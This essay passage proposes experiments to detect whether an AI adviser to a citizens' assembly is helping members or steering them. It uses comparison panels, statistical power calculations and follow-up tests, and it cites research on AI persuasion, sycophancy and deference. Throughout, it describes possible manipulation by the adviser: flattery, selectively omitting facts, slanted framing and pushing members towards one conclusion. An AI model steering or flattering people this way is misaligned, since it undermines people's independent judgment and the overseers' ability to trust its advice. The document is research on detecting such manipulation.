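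These results suggest that a weaker party can benefit from a stronger adviser but is vulnerable when it hears only one side. However, they come from questions with known answers, and the question about digital settlement has no known answer. In a graded series of advisers, a weaker one is useful mainly because it is easier to check. Investigators may have studied an older model for years, and it is probably less able to produce a subtle argument that they would miss. If opinion moves much further with the strongest adviser than with weaker ones, its extra abilities matter.

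But a weaker adviser can share the stronger one's faults, because developers train both on much of the same text and often train small models on the output of large ones. Suppose that support reaches 6.2 with the weaker adviser and 7.0 with the strongest. If both leave out the fact that nobody could recall the settlers, and this omission raises support by 0.5 on each panel, the gap of 0.8 doesn't show its effect. Only a comparison with people who had neither adviser would reveal it, so a weaker model can't replace an unassisted panel.

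Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how six models from different companies changed people's views, and they point to earlier work in which political biases were highly correlated across models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found clearer differences in persuasive power, with Claude Sonnet 4 the most persuasive of four models and Grok 4 the least. Models may therefore lean the same way in ordinary conversation but differ in how much they can change people's views when used to persuade. All of these models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

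A weaker model from another company might share fewer of the strongest adviser's biases, but it would also differ in ways unrelated to strength. For example, the way a company finishes training a model can affect how persuasive it is more than the model's size does. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size and found that the newer one moved opinion 3.5 points further on a 100-point scale. They estimated that training a model with a hundred times as much computing power would add only 3.2 points.

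Organisers can avoid this problem by limiting the strongest adviser instead of replacing it. Hackenburg and colleagues did so in their 2026 contest between AI and elite debaters. The AI normally wrote almost 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. Both arms used the same model, so the difference came from how much it wrote and how fast. If the assembly's strongest adviser also writes more than the weaker one, organisers should cap both at the same length so that they don't mistake the effect of length for a difference in ability.

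### When the effect grows with the model

If support rises from 5.0 without aid to 6.2 with the weaker adviser and 7.0 with the strongest, that is good evidence that the adviser causes the change, just as a side effect that grows with the dose of a drug is good evidence that the drug causes it. An investigator might also conclude that powerful AI is steering the assembly, but the rise is not evidence that the change is bad. A better adviser should correct more mistakes and explain its reasons more clearly, and that would produce the same results.

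In the largest study of the question, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found signs of both. They estimated that persuasion rises by about 1.6 points each time the computing power behind a model grows tenfold. Among models they had trained for conversation in the same way, the larger ones also made more accurate claims, which looks like better help. But several methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims in each short conversation, more than an assembly member could check in that time. Its claims were accurate 62 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

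The researchers assigned these models the positions they argued for, so a better choice of position does not explain why the stronger models were more persuasive. The results show what models can do when told to argue for a position, but not how an adviser behaves without such instructions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures a model's tendency to manipulate separately from how well the manipulation works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises a concern about this tendency, since training on people's ratings may reward a model for manipulating them, but it also notes that there is little evidence about how large such effects will become.

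How the effect changes across the series also can't show whether an adviser is helping people or steering them. The effect of help should level off once the adviser has corrected every mistake it can, but the effect of steering may level off too, because people can be persuaded only so far.

One further arm would help tell the explanations apart. Investigators would collect the arguments the strongest adviser used with its panel. Human checkers would remove false claims and add the best objections the adviser had left out. The weaker adviser would then present this checked material to a new panel from the same pool. Handing out the material on paper would be simpler, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a short written message, so a paper version might be less persuasive for reasons unrelated to steering.

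If the new panel finishes near 7.0, the strongest adviser's extra 0.8 points probably came from reasons that survive checking, which counts in favour of its advice. If the panel finishes near 6.2, the extra movement depended on false claims, omissions or the way the strongest adviser put its case. The weaker adviser might also have explained good arguments badly, so organisers should test whether members understood them before attributing the difference to steering. The arm's reliability also depends on its checkers, who could pass an argument with a flaw too subtle for them to see.

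## Measuring the difference between panels

A difference between an assisted and an unassisted panel means little unless it is larger than the difference that could arise between two unassisted panels. Human groups often reach different answers to the same question. Part of this variation comes from chance differences in membership, since one panel may happen to get more sceptics. The rest comes from the discussion itself. For example, a persuasive member speaks early, others repeat her argument, and the panel ends up moving a long way towards a position that another panel barely discussed.

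A difference between assisted and unassisted panels counts as a divergence only if it is larger than chance would explain. Investigators therefore need to know how much human panels vary when nobody uses AI.

### Human panels on the same question

Organisers rarely run the same panel twice because panels are expensive, but *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two five-day citizens' juries in England, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. Each had 18 members, and both had the same facilitators, materials and presentations. The jurors chose between three AI systems, separately for diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, recruiting staff and a decision in criminal justice. One system explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than human experts, one was as accurate as the experts and explained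 its decisions partly, and one was more accurate than the experts but explained nothing.

The two juries voted similarly on three of the four uses. For strokes and kidneys, about nine in ten jurors chose the most accurate system. But on recruitment, the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the compromise. If jurors had voted independently, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in fifty. But they had spent days talking to each other, and a gap could have appeared in any of four votes, so this one isn't very surprising. If only the Coventry jury had used an AI adviser, an investigator might easily have credited the adviser with the preference for the compromise.

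The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* had many more panels. It showed 64 mock juries a video of a staged trial for rape or assault, with deliberately balanced evidence, and gave them up to 90 minutes to reach a verdict. Fifty juries acquitted, seven convicted and seven could not agree. Some of this variation came from differences in the juries' rules, since all seven that could not agree had been required to reach a unanimous verdict. Of the 32 juries that could decide by simple majority, 26 acquitted and six convicted. In 30 of those 32, the verdict matched what most jurors had privately thought before the discussion, so the result depended largely on who happened to be on the jury.

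Discussion can also make a small initial difference much larger. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, held three juries on wind farms in Scottish towns, with 14 to 18 members each. Aberfeldy already had a wind farm nearby, Helensburgh faced a proposal for one, and Coldstream had neither. On a scale of support for wind power from −12 to 12, Aberfeldy began at 4.3 and Helensburgh at 0.4. After two days of evidence and discussion, Aberfeldy was at 2.3 and Helensburgh at −8.2. The gap between them, converted to a 0 to 10 scale, grew from 1.6 points to 4.4 without any AI.

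Thompson and colleagues chose the towns because they differed, so chance did not produce the whole gap. Helensburgh is near a nuclear submarine base, and several of its jurors preferred nuclear power. But an accident that could happen to any small panel also contributed. Most of the recruits who failed to turn up in Helensburgh had expressed moderate support for wind energy, and the one juror who still favoured wind farms reported feeling like "the only one". The jury's views shifted mostly on the first day, while it was questioning the same witnesses that Aberfeldy heard, so identical evidence can affect two panels differently.

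Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie, in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, found a similar pattern in Colorado. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, so the groups from the two cities ended up further apart. Members of each group also ended up more alike.

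Some evidence, however, suggests that a group's decisions can be repeatable. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, brought the same online juries together again for similar cases, after changing members' pseudonyms so that they did not realise they had met before. The researchers had expected early remarks to send the same jury in different directions, but juries were as consistent as individuals. This suggests that whoever speaks first influences the decision less than expected. It is weaker evidence about the difference between two separate panels, which also have different members.

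### How many panels a comparison needs

If organisers could repeat an assembly many times with new members, the panels' averages would scatter. The variance of a panel's average, which measures that scatter, is:

σ²[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] / *m*

- σ is the standard deviation of individual members' final ratings, or roughly how far a typical member is from the overall average.
- *m* is the number of members on the panel.
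- ρ is the correlation between the ratings of two members of the same panel. At 0, they are no more alike than members of different panels. At 1, every panel is unanimous, and asking all 50 members reveals no more than asking one.

Just after panels are drawn at random, ρ is zero apart from chance differences. Members of each panel then become more alike as they hear the same remarks and persuade each other. The published figures from the Scottish wind farm juries imply that ρ rose from roughly 0.05 at the start to 0.5 at the end. Those three juries came from towns chosen to be different, so they are a poor guide to panels drawn from a single pool, where ρ should be much lower. Still, the rise shows why investigators can't assume that ρ stays near zero.

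Suppose that σ is 2.5 on the 0 to 10 scale for digital settlement, each panel has 50 members, and ρ is 0.05. With one assisted and one unassisted panel, the margin of error follows in four steps:

1. The term in square brackets is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The panel's average therefore has 3.45 times the variance it would have if the members had never met.
2. The variance of one panel's average is 6.25 × 3.45 / 50 = 0.431.
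3. The variance of the difference between two panels is twice that, or 0.8625. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.93 points.
4. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of about ±1.8 points.

The panels could therefore easily differ by a point and a half even if the adviser had no effect. An investigator who treated the 100 members as independent would calculate a margin of only ±1.0 and mistake that difference for an effect. The gap between averages of 5 and 7 in the settlement example just exceeds the correct margin. If the panels instead voted yes or no, and the shares in favour were 70 and 50 percent, the same method would give a margin of about ±35 percentage points, so the 20-point gap could well be chance.

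Enlarging the panels does little to reduce the margin of error, so it is better to add more panels. Even with an unlimited number of members in each panel, the margin would be ±1.5 points, because the panels could still reach different results.

Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80 percent power. For that, the true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach statistical significance, plus 0.84 so that four results in five will reach it. With *k* panels in each arm, the variance of the difference falls to 0.8625 / *k*. To detect a difference of one point:

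*k* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.8625 / 1² = 6.8

Rounding up gives seven panels per arm, or 700 people in all. A stricter calculation gives eight panels per arm, because investigators would have to estimate the variation between panels from only a few panels. The number needed depends heavily on ρ, as the table shows for panels of 50.

| ρ | Margin with one panel per arm | Panels per arm to detect one point |
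|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1.0 | 2 |
| 0.01 | ±1.2 | 3 |
| 0.05 | ±1.8 | 7 |
| 0.10 | ±2.4 | 12 |
| 0.20 | ±3.2 | 22 |

Nobody knows ρ for a question about digital settlers. Organisers could estimate it by first running several unassisted panels on the question. Those panels could also count towards the baseline if they met under the same conditions.

Smaller panels could reduce the number of people needed from 700 to 450, because nine panels of 25 per arm would be enough if ρ stayed at 0.05. But a small panel is more likely to have only one person on one side, as happened in Helensburgh, and ρ may then be higher.

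Adjusting for members' initial ratings also helps. In the example, differences between individuals account for about 0.12 of the variance of 0.43, and the tendency of each panel to move in its own direction accounts for the other 0.31. The adjustment mainly reduces the 0.12. It would correct for a panel that began with too many sceptics, but not for the influence of a single eloquent member who won over the rest.

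### DeliberationBench

Few assemblies can afford fourteen panels. A deliberative poll creates many small groups more cheaply by randomly dividing one large sample. *DeliberationBench* uses past polls of this kind as its standard. The four American polls had between 393 and 962 participants and covered voting rules, climate and energy, taxes and benefits, and how chatbots should behave.

Hewitt and colleagues randomly assigned each of their 4,088 participants one of twelve topics from those polls and one of six AI models. Each person rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10 before and after the chat. A quarter of the participants were in the travel control group. The researchers told the models in the discussion group only to hide their names, because they wanted to see what influence the models have by default.

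Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. Some people moved up and others down, so Hewitt and colleagues calculated the average shift for each of the 65 proposals and compared it with the shift in the original poll. The two sets of shifts were positively associated (p = 0.02 for the political proposals and p = 0.01 for the chatbot ones). The association also held within each political party and among people who started with similar attitudes.

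The travel group showed no significant link (p = 0.46 and 0.26), but it had only about 85 people per topic, which may have been too few to detect a weak link. A direct test of whether the link was stronger in the discussion group would be more convincing than finding it significant in one group but not the other.

The table shows how far disagreement narrowed in the polls but not after the AI conversations, in points on the 0 to 10 scale.

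| Change | Deliberative polls | AI conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, political proposals | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Standard deviation, chatbot proposals | −0.13 | +0.10 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The increase in spread after the AI conversations was statistically significant (p < 0.01). However, it was not significantly larger than the change in the travel group (p = 0.07), so some of it may come from answering the same questions twice. The researchers had not planned the analysis of the party gap in advance. The gap fell significantly in the polls (p = 0.02), and its small rise after the AI conversations was not significant (p = 0.71). The results give good reason to think that talking to a chatbot doesn't bring people's views closer together as a deliberative poll does, but only weak evidence that it moves them further apart.

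The association between shifts is also easy to overinterpret, because an adviser with a steady bias against change could still score very well on it. Suppose the polls raised support for three proposals by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 points, and AI conversations changed it by −0.4, 0 and +0.4. The shifts would be perfectly correlated, because the proposals are in the same order with the same gaps between them. Yet the AI conversations would have left support for every proposal 0.6 points lower than the polls would have, and lowered support for the first one instead of raising it.

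Hewitt and colleagues had a good reason to compare shifts rather than final opinions, because they surveyed different people years after the polls. Comparing shifts partly corrects for different starting points, but not for new facts, which can change how persuasive an argument is, so the researchers left out immigration and other issues. They expect many of the proposals they kept to need new polls soon.

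All participants in both the polls and the experiment lived in the United States, so the result may not apply elsewhere. Comparing private chats with group discussion also cannot isolate what an AI adviser would add to an assembly.

### Spread, reasons, options and confidence

Averages are a sensible main measure, but panels with the same average can differ in other ways. Organisers should pick the main measure before the panels meet, because every extra comparison is another chance to be misled. If they test five unrelated measures at the usual 5 percent level, they have a 23 percent chance of at least one false alarm. In *DeliberationBench*, the six models' effects differed significantly on only one of twelve topics, emissions targets (p = 0.01). Twelve tests will produce at least one p-value that small about 11 percent of the time even if the models are identical, so Hewitt and colleagues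 were right to discount the difference.

A flattering adviser could widen the spread of opinion without moving the average, but changes in spread are hard to detect. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 and members answer independently, detecting a difference of 0.5 in the standard deviation takes about 200 people per arm, and detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 4,900. Comparing the same people before and after, as *DeliberationBench* does, requires fewer people.

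Investigators should measure the spread between panels as well as within them. In Colorado, discussion reduced disagreement within the groups and increased it between the cities. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues distinguish homogenisation, in which a group's opinions become less varied, from polarisation, in which its average moves towards the nearer extreme. An AI adviser could instead give every assisted panel the same arguments, so that all seven finish close together while the seven unassisted panels scatter. The average might still be the same in both arms. ρ would then differ between the arms, and investigators would have to estimate it separately for each.

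The question's format can affect how much panels' answers differ. *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) found that deliberation made erratic dollar awards for punitive damages even more erratic. A scale with fixed ends prevents a panel from naming an enormous figure, but deliberation can still widen the differences between panels. When people rated how severe the punishment should be, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones.

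Members' reasons can show differences between panels that their ratings don't show. Two panels might both average 5 on settlement, one because members worry that nobody could recall the settlers and the other because they worry about the cost. An assembly could collect reasons the way Van der Veer and colleagues did. Jurors first listed the advantages and disadvantages of each system in small groups and marked the most important ones. Each juror then voted anonymously and typed up to three reasons. One defended the unexplained kidney system by saying that a lottery winner doesn't need to know what order the balls came up in. The researchers who sorted the reasons into themes had not helped to run the juries, and a second researcher independently sorted a tenth of the reasons as a check.

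Researchers should also count the options each panel seriously considered and the different options considered across all the panels in each arm. If every panel discusses six options and the assisted panels all discuss the same six, the assisted arm has considered only six in total, while the unassisted arm might have considered fifteen. Each panel supplies one count, so adding members to the panels does not make the comparison more precise.

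The options on the ballot matter at least as much. Some of the Scottish mock juries could choose "not proven", then a second form of acquittal in Scots law, as well as "guilty" or "not guilty". Of the 26 three-verdict juries that acquitted, 24 chose "not proven". Even before discussion, 28 percent of jurors with three verdicts favoured conviction, compared with 38 percent of those with two. If an adviser proposes a new option during an assembly, the assisted panel may vote on a different ballot from the unassisted panel. Organisers can handle this by having both panels vote first on the original ballot and then on one that includes every option either panel came up with.

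Members should also rate their confidence and say what would change their minds. Two panels might both give settlement 6 out of 10, one because its members are certain of that score and the other because its members have no idea. Confidence ratings can also help show whether people were persuaded or simply gave way. In the Scottish study, about a third of jurors favoured a guilty verdict before discussion. Afterwards, 32 percent did in juries that needed only a simple majority, compared with 20 percent in juries that had to be unanimous. The Scottish Government report raises the possibility that some jurors changed sides to help their jury finish. Both panels therefore need the same voting rule. If the assisted panel had to agree on a joint text while the unassisted panel could take a vote, the pressure to agree could be mistaken for an effect of the adviser.

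## What agreement or disagreement between the panels shows

Suppose organisers have run enough panels to rule out chance, and unassisted panels average 5 on the 0 to 10 scale for digital settlement while assisted panels average 7. The adviser moved opinion by about 2 points, and people who distrust AI will suspect steering. The strength of the gap as evidence for steering depends on how often an honest adviser would produce one as large.

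The effect on the probability of steering can be worked out with some invented numbers. Before the panels meet, investigators think there is a 10 percent chance that the adviser steers people. They expect a large divergence in 60 percent of cases with steering and in 30 percent of cases without it, since good advice changes minds too. Out of 1,000 such assemblies, 100 would have a steering adviser, and 60 of those would show a large divergence. Of the other 900, 270 would show one. Steering is therefore present in 60 of the 330 divergences:

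P(steering | divergence) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 18%

Among the 670 assemblies without a large divergence, 40 have a steering adviser, about 6 percent. Finding a large divergence therefore nearly doubles the probability of steering, and finding none lowers it by about two fifths. An assembly that treated every large divergence as proof of steering would be wrong about four times out of five, and one that treated agreement as proof of no steering would miss 40 of the 100 steering advisers. To do better, investigators have to find out what caused the divergence.

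### Causes and their traces

| Possible cause | Trace it would leave |
|---|---|
| Facts that only the assisted panel had | Assisted members cite them, and unassisted members did not know them |
| An error that the assisted panel avoided | Unassisted members get a factual question wrong, and those who do are less keen on settlement |
| Flattery | Members move further in the direction they already leaned, and grow more confident |
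| Framing | Members repeat the adviser's terms, and the gap changes when organisers reword the question |
| Steering towards one conclusion | Members move the same way wherever they started, and transcripts show missing objections |
| Different weights on values | Both panels accept the same facts and arguments but disagree about which matter most |

Flattery and slanted framing are often forms of steering too, but they leave different traces from a push towards one conclusion. Several causes can operate at once, and a trace can have an innocent explanation. For example, members would all move the same way if they had learned an important new fact.

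Flattery can raise a panel's average only if more members initially lean one way than the other. It can also be hard to detect. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports both effects across three experiments with 3,285 people. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that people who discussed a real quarrel with a flattering AI became more convinced they were right.

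In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied 1,500 people who each made ten decisions, such as how much money to give someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some of them consulted an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, but it still brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. This effect was weaker with a more flattering version of the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think the flattery did influence people but that useful information usually outweighed it.

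So a panel can have a flattering adviser even if its members' views converge. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) discusses the distinction between the position a chatbot takes and how it speaks. Organisers could apply this distinction by giving a new panel the same adviser with the same arguments but without the praise. If support still reaches 7, the praise did not cause the gap.

Steering towards one conclusion may be just as hard for members to notice. In the Hong Kong experiment on moral judgments, Teng and colleagues found that participants rated a neutral chatbot and the one that shifted their views as about equally convincing. A clearer sign of steering was that participants' views on how severely the wrongdoer should be punished, which the chatbot had no instructions to change, moved less consistently than their ratings of how wrong the act was.

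Investigators could look for a similar mismatch in the assembly. If assisted members become keener on digital settlement but no more willing to launch other machines that nobody can call back, the adviser may have changed one answer without changing how they think about the issue. This would only be a hint, because Teng and colleagues' study was small and, as they point out, people's judgments about punishment are partly separate from their judgments about wrongness.

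### Three follow-up tests

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find what changes people's beliefs by removing possible causes one at a time. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory talked to an AI that argued against it. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points out of 100. Telling people that the AI wanted to change their minds, presenting the conversation as a debate, and halving the length of the replies all made no detectable difference. When the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Facts and arguments therefore seem to account for most of the effect, although the comparisons could reliably detect only a loss of more than half of it.

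An assembly can work in the other direction by giving the unassisted panels what the assisted panels had, one part at a time. Facts should come first, then written reasons, then discussion, because reasons contain facts and a discussion contains both. The assembly keeps the unassisted panels' original votes as the baseline. Some of these panels should vote again with nothing new, to show how much of any change comes from voting twice.

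To test whether facts explain the gap, human checkers go through the adviser's transcripts, correct or delete false claims, and write up what remains as a plain text without a recommendation. The unassisted panels then read it. If they rise from 5 to 6.6, missing facts or uncorrected mistakes explain most of the gap, and investigators no longer need flattery or the adviser's manner to explain that part. The remaining 0.4 may only reflect the written format, since Costello and colleagues found in their second experiment that a single written message had about 79 percent of the effect of a full conversation. If the panels stay near 5, and a short quiz shows that they understood the text, a lack of facts was not the main cause.

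Even when facts change people's views, the selection of facts can steer them. Some people, like Stafford in *Language models are persuasive*, are reassured by findings that models persuade in the same way people do, by citing evidence and making arguments. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model told to use facts and evidence was 27 percent more persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as it could. But the model was arguing for an assigned side, so its task gave it no reason to look for facts that favoured the other.

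The checkers should therefore write two versions of the text, one with only the adviser's facts and one that adds relevant facts the adviser left out. If support rises to 6.6 with the first version but only to 5.3 with the second, most of the gap came from the adviser's choice of facts.

We can use the result of the fuller version to update the probability of steering. Suppose the gap remains in 80 percent of divergences caused partly by steering and in 40 percent of the others. The probability of steering then rises from 18 to about 31 percent if the gap remains, and falls to about 7 percent if it closes.

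Next, the unassisted panels read the reasons that assisted members wrote when they voted. If support then rises to nearly 7, the arguments persuade people without the adviser, so its charm and its attention to each member are not needed to explain the gap. Slanted framing could still explain it, because members may have copied that framing into their reasons. If support doesn't change, unfamiliarity with these arguments is not the main cause of the gap. The remaining possible causes are the adviser's manner, members' trust in its recommendation, and differences in how members weigh values.

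Assisted members should read the unassisted panels' reasons too. If many assisted members withdraw their support when they learn that nobody could recall the settlers, the adviser probably omitted or played down that objection.

Finally, members of both kinds of panel meet in small mixed groups, without AI, to question each other. They then vote again in private. Assisted members should be allowed to bring the checked text, because they can't be expected to remember everything the adviser told them. Without it, a member might fail to persuade anyone only because she has forgotten most of what persuaded her. In their 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation from the unrestricted AI, and the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion.

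The votes after this meeting could go several ways:

- Unassisted members move towards 7. The case for settlement has survived questioning by people who never spoke to the adviser, so it does not depend on the adviser's presence. It could still contain an error that nobody in the room can detect.
- Assisted members move back towards 5. They had probably relied on something they could not defend, which makes a settled difference in values unlikely to be the whole explanation.
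- Everyone ends up near 6. Members may have learned from each other or merely split the difference, so this result rules out little.
- Nobody moves, although each side can state the other's case to the other's satisfaction. This rules out missing facts and unheard arguments as the main cause.

In the last case, the most likely explanation is that the two sides weigh values differently. Assisted members may care more about the lives the settlers could lead, and unassisted members more about keeping humanity's options open. The adviser could have caused this difference by making good arguments or by steering the assisted members, and these tests would not show which.

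### Stated reasons and real causes

Members' written reasons can explain a gap only if those reasons changed their minds. Experiments on moral advice cast doubt on whether they did. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) asked 663 British adults about everyday dilemmas. In one, someone agrees to sell a laptop to an uncle for 200 dollars, then learns it would sell for 300 online. Participants answered on a 100-point scale from selfish to generous, tried an AI adviser on other problems, and then saw it recommend the selfish option.

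Some participants got the recommendation with good reasons, such as the uses they could find for the extra money. Others got it with a neutral restatement of the dilemma. A third group got it with absurd reasons, including a prediction by fortune-telling squirrels.

The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and adding good reasons did not move them significantly further. Absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this backfire and advise caution about it. Their proposed explanation is that people quickly check advice for obvious faults and defer to the recommendation if the advice seems good enough.

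Two other results fit this explanation. In an earlier experiment by Landes and colleagues, with 490 people, some participants first saw the adviser give useless answers, such as recommending daily interpretive dance to someone who asked about lazy teammates. These participants trusted the adviser less, but its later advice influenced them about as much as everyone else. In *Justification optional* (2026), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl report a separate experiment with 1,269 people, who accepted moral advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them. This was true whether they thought the advice came from a chatbot or a human adviser.

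Moral reasons may still have an effect. The averages Landes and colleagues report imply a shift of roughly 10 points with good reasons and 7 without, and their experiment was too small to rule out a real difference of that size. Most people also know the arguments for keeping a promise and for taking more money, so participants probably learned little from the good reasons, whereas few assembly members will know the arguments about digital settlers. In the conspiracy experiment, where the dispute was about facts, evidence had a large effect. The settlement question involves both facts and values, so members might follow the adviser's evidence on the physics and defer to its recommendation on the ethics.

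Investigators should therefore treat written reasons as evidence of what members think, not as a reliable account of why they changed their minds. A member might write that the physics persuaded her when she had mostly trusted the recommendation. In the laptop experiment, people given good reasons reported rethinking more than those given none, although they had not moved significantly further. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, found that people underestimated how much a chatbot's moral advice had influenced them.

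Organisers can check for deference by splitting the unassisted panels into two groups before they read any reasons. One group learns only that the adviser recommended permitting settlement, and the other reads the reasons with the recommendation removed. If the recommendation alone raises support from 5 to 6.5 and the reasons alone raise it to 5.3, deference accounts for most of the gap, whatever members wrote.

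If 70 members of an assembly vote for settlement mainly because the adviser recommended it, their votes are closer to one opinion than to 70 separate judgments. Such deference can still be sensible, as it often is with a doctor.

### When the panels agree

If both kinds of panel instead average 6, they may both be right. Or they may share an error, perhaps because they heard the same mistaken witness or grew up with the same prejudice. The unassisted members may also have absorbed the adviser's views from years of using AI.

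Agreement between panels is stronger evidence when the panels are more independent. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a right answer and each panel finds it 70 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right in 49 percent of cases and both are wrong in 9 percent, so a verdict they agree on is right 84 percent of the time. If they get their views from the same source and always agree, their shared verdict is right only 70 percent of the time, the same as one panel's verdict alone.

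Suppose that earlier exposure to AI reduces the chance of a large divergence between the panels from 60 to 35 percent in cases with steering, and from 30 to 20 percent in cases without. Agreement then lowers the probability of steering from 10 percent to about 8 percent, compared with about 6 percent if there had been no earlier exposure.

Help and steering may also have cancelled out, which the test with checked facts can reveal. Suppose the unassisted panels' support falls from 6 to 5 after they read the checked facts, while support in the assisted panels, which already knew those facts, stays at 6. Something else must have kept the assisted panels' support up, and investigators should look for it in the transcripts.

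Organisers can look for a shared error by asking critics from outside both panels to write the best objection that both panels missed. If both panels change their votes after reading it, their earlier agreement was poor evidence that they were right. Agreement is stronger evidence when the panels reach it for different reasons, because they are then less likely to have copied the same source.

### Who has to explain an unexplained gap

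Some of a divergence may remain unexplained after every test. People disagree about whether the assembly should then presume that something has gone wrong.

One side would treat the gap between the panels as a warning. An unassisted panel at least makes familiar human mistakes, whereas a widely used AI adviser could repeat the same mistake in every assembly. Nobody can check whether the adviser should have changed people's minds without knowing why it did. The evidence that people defer to AI strengthens this case, because even an excellent argument in the transcript may not have persuaded the members.

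The other side expects better thinking to reach different conclusions from the baseline. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* argues that AI systems are likely to get closer than humans to the right answers on important moral questions, even if they don't get them fully right. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* judges that the best models are probably already better at moral reasoning than the median human. Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, argues in an interview with Forethought that locking in current human values would be a cosmic catastrophe. On this view, an assembly that returns to the baseline whenever it can't explain a gap between the panels will keep its present errors, and an adviser that never changed anyone's conclusion would be useless.

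This is a good objection to treating the unassisted verdict as correct. But even if an AI system reasons well about ethics, the people it advises may only copy its answer instead of reasoning well themselves. And the fact that AI systems could do good moral philosophy doesn't show that this one did.

Much of the dispute is about two numbers in the calculation at the start: how often an honest adviser causes a large divergence, and how likely steering is before any divergence is seen. An enthusiast may expect an honest adviser to cause a large divergence 60 percent of the time. A divergence is then equally likely with and without steering, so the probability of steering stays at 10 percent. A sceptic may accept the original figures for divergence but start with a 40 percent chance of steering, which a divergence then raises to 57 percent. Both can be reasoning correctly from their assumptions,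 so they need evidence about those assumptions.

One way to get evidence is to give new panels an adviser told to argue the opposite case. In the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, both selfish and generous advice moved people's answers in the direction advised. If an equally capable adviser arguing against settlement can move new panels from 5 down to 3 as easily as the original adviser moved panels up to 7, the original movement gives little evidence about whether settlement is a good idea. If the opposing adviser barely moves them, and checkers find that it made its case competently, the burden of proof should shift towards those who reject the original advice.

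The adviser's record should also affect who has to explain a divergence between the panels. Suppose the adviser has caused 20 large divergences on practice questions, and follow-up tests traced 18 of them to facts and arguments that survived checking. It would then be reasonable to ask critics of the next divergence for a specific reason to suspect it, such as a missing objection. If eight of the 20 had depended on omissions or false claims, the adviser's supporters should have to explain the next divergence. They should also have to explain it if the adviser has no record and the decision can't be reversed. A good record on taxes and energy would be only modest evidence about the adviser's reliability on digital minds, and a company that retrains its adviser would have to rebuild much of its record.

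## Whether the comparison keeps its value when advisers far surpass people

An adviser with a long record of sound arguments deserves more trust than a new one. If advisers keep improving, they may eventually reason so much better than people that comparing them with an unassisted panel seems pointless. Organisers might still find large disagreements about digital settlers, but the obvious explanation would be that the unassisted panel had made mistakes.

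### The reliability argument

A sceptic about unassisted panels can make the case in four steps:

1. A benchmark should be at least as reliable as whatever it tests.
2. AI advisers will reason far better than unassisted people, including about moral questions.
3. When an adviser and an unassisted panel disagree, the panel will therefore usually be wrong.
4. Comparing them will therefore mostly reveal human error.

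Step 3 follows from arithmetic if advisers become good enough. Suppose a panel gets 70 percent of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right, and all the questions have right answers. An adviser that gets 75 percent right, and whose mistakes are independent of the panel's, will disagree with the panel on 400 questions and be right on 225 of those, or 56 percent. If the adviser improves to 99 percent, it will disagree with the panel on 304 questions and be right on 297, or 98 percent.

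Parts of mathematics have already reached this point. In November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence used AI to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that a proof-checking program had certified the proof and that human experts had gone through and understood it. If a panel of mathematicians without AI had voted that the conjecture was false, their vote would have cast no doubt on the proof.

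AI systems have nearly caught up with professional forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) compared ten professionals with the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

Mathematics and forecasting don't need a human panel as their benchmark, because mathematicians can run a proof through a checker and forecasters can wait for the event. People know that AI has caught up with them in these fields because these tests don't depend on human judgment. People have no such test for whether digital minds should settle other star systems.

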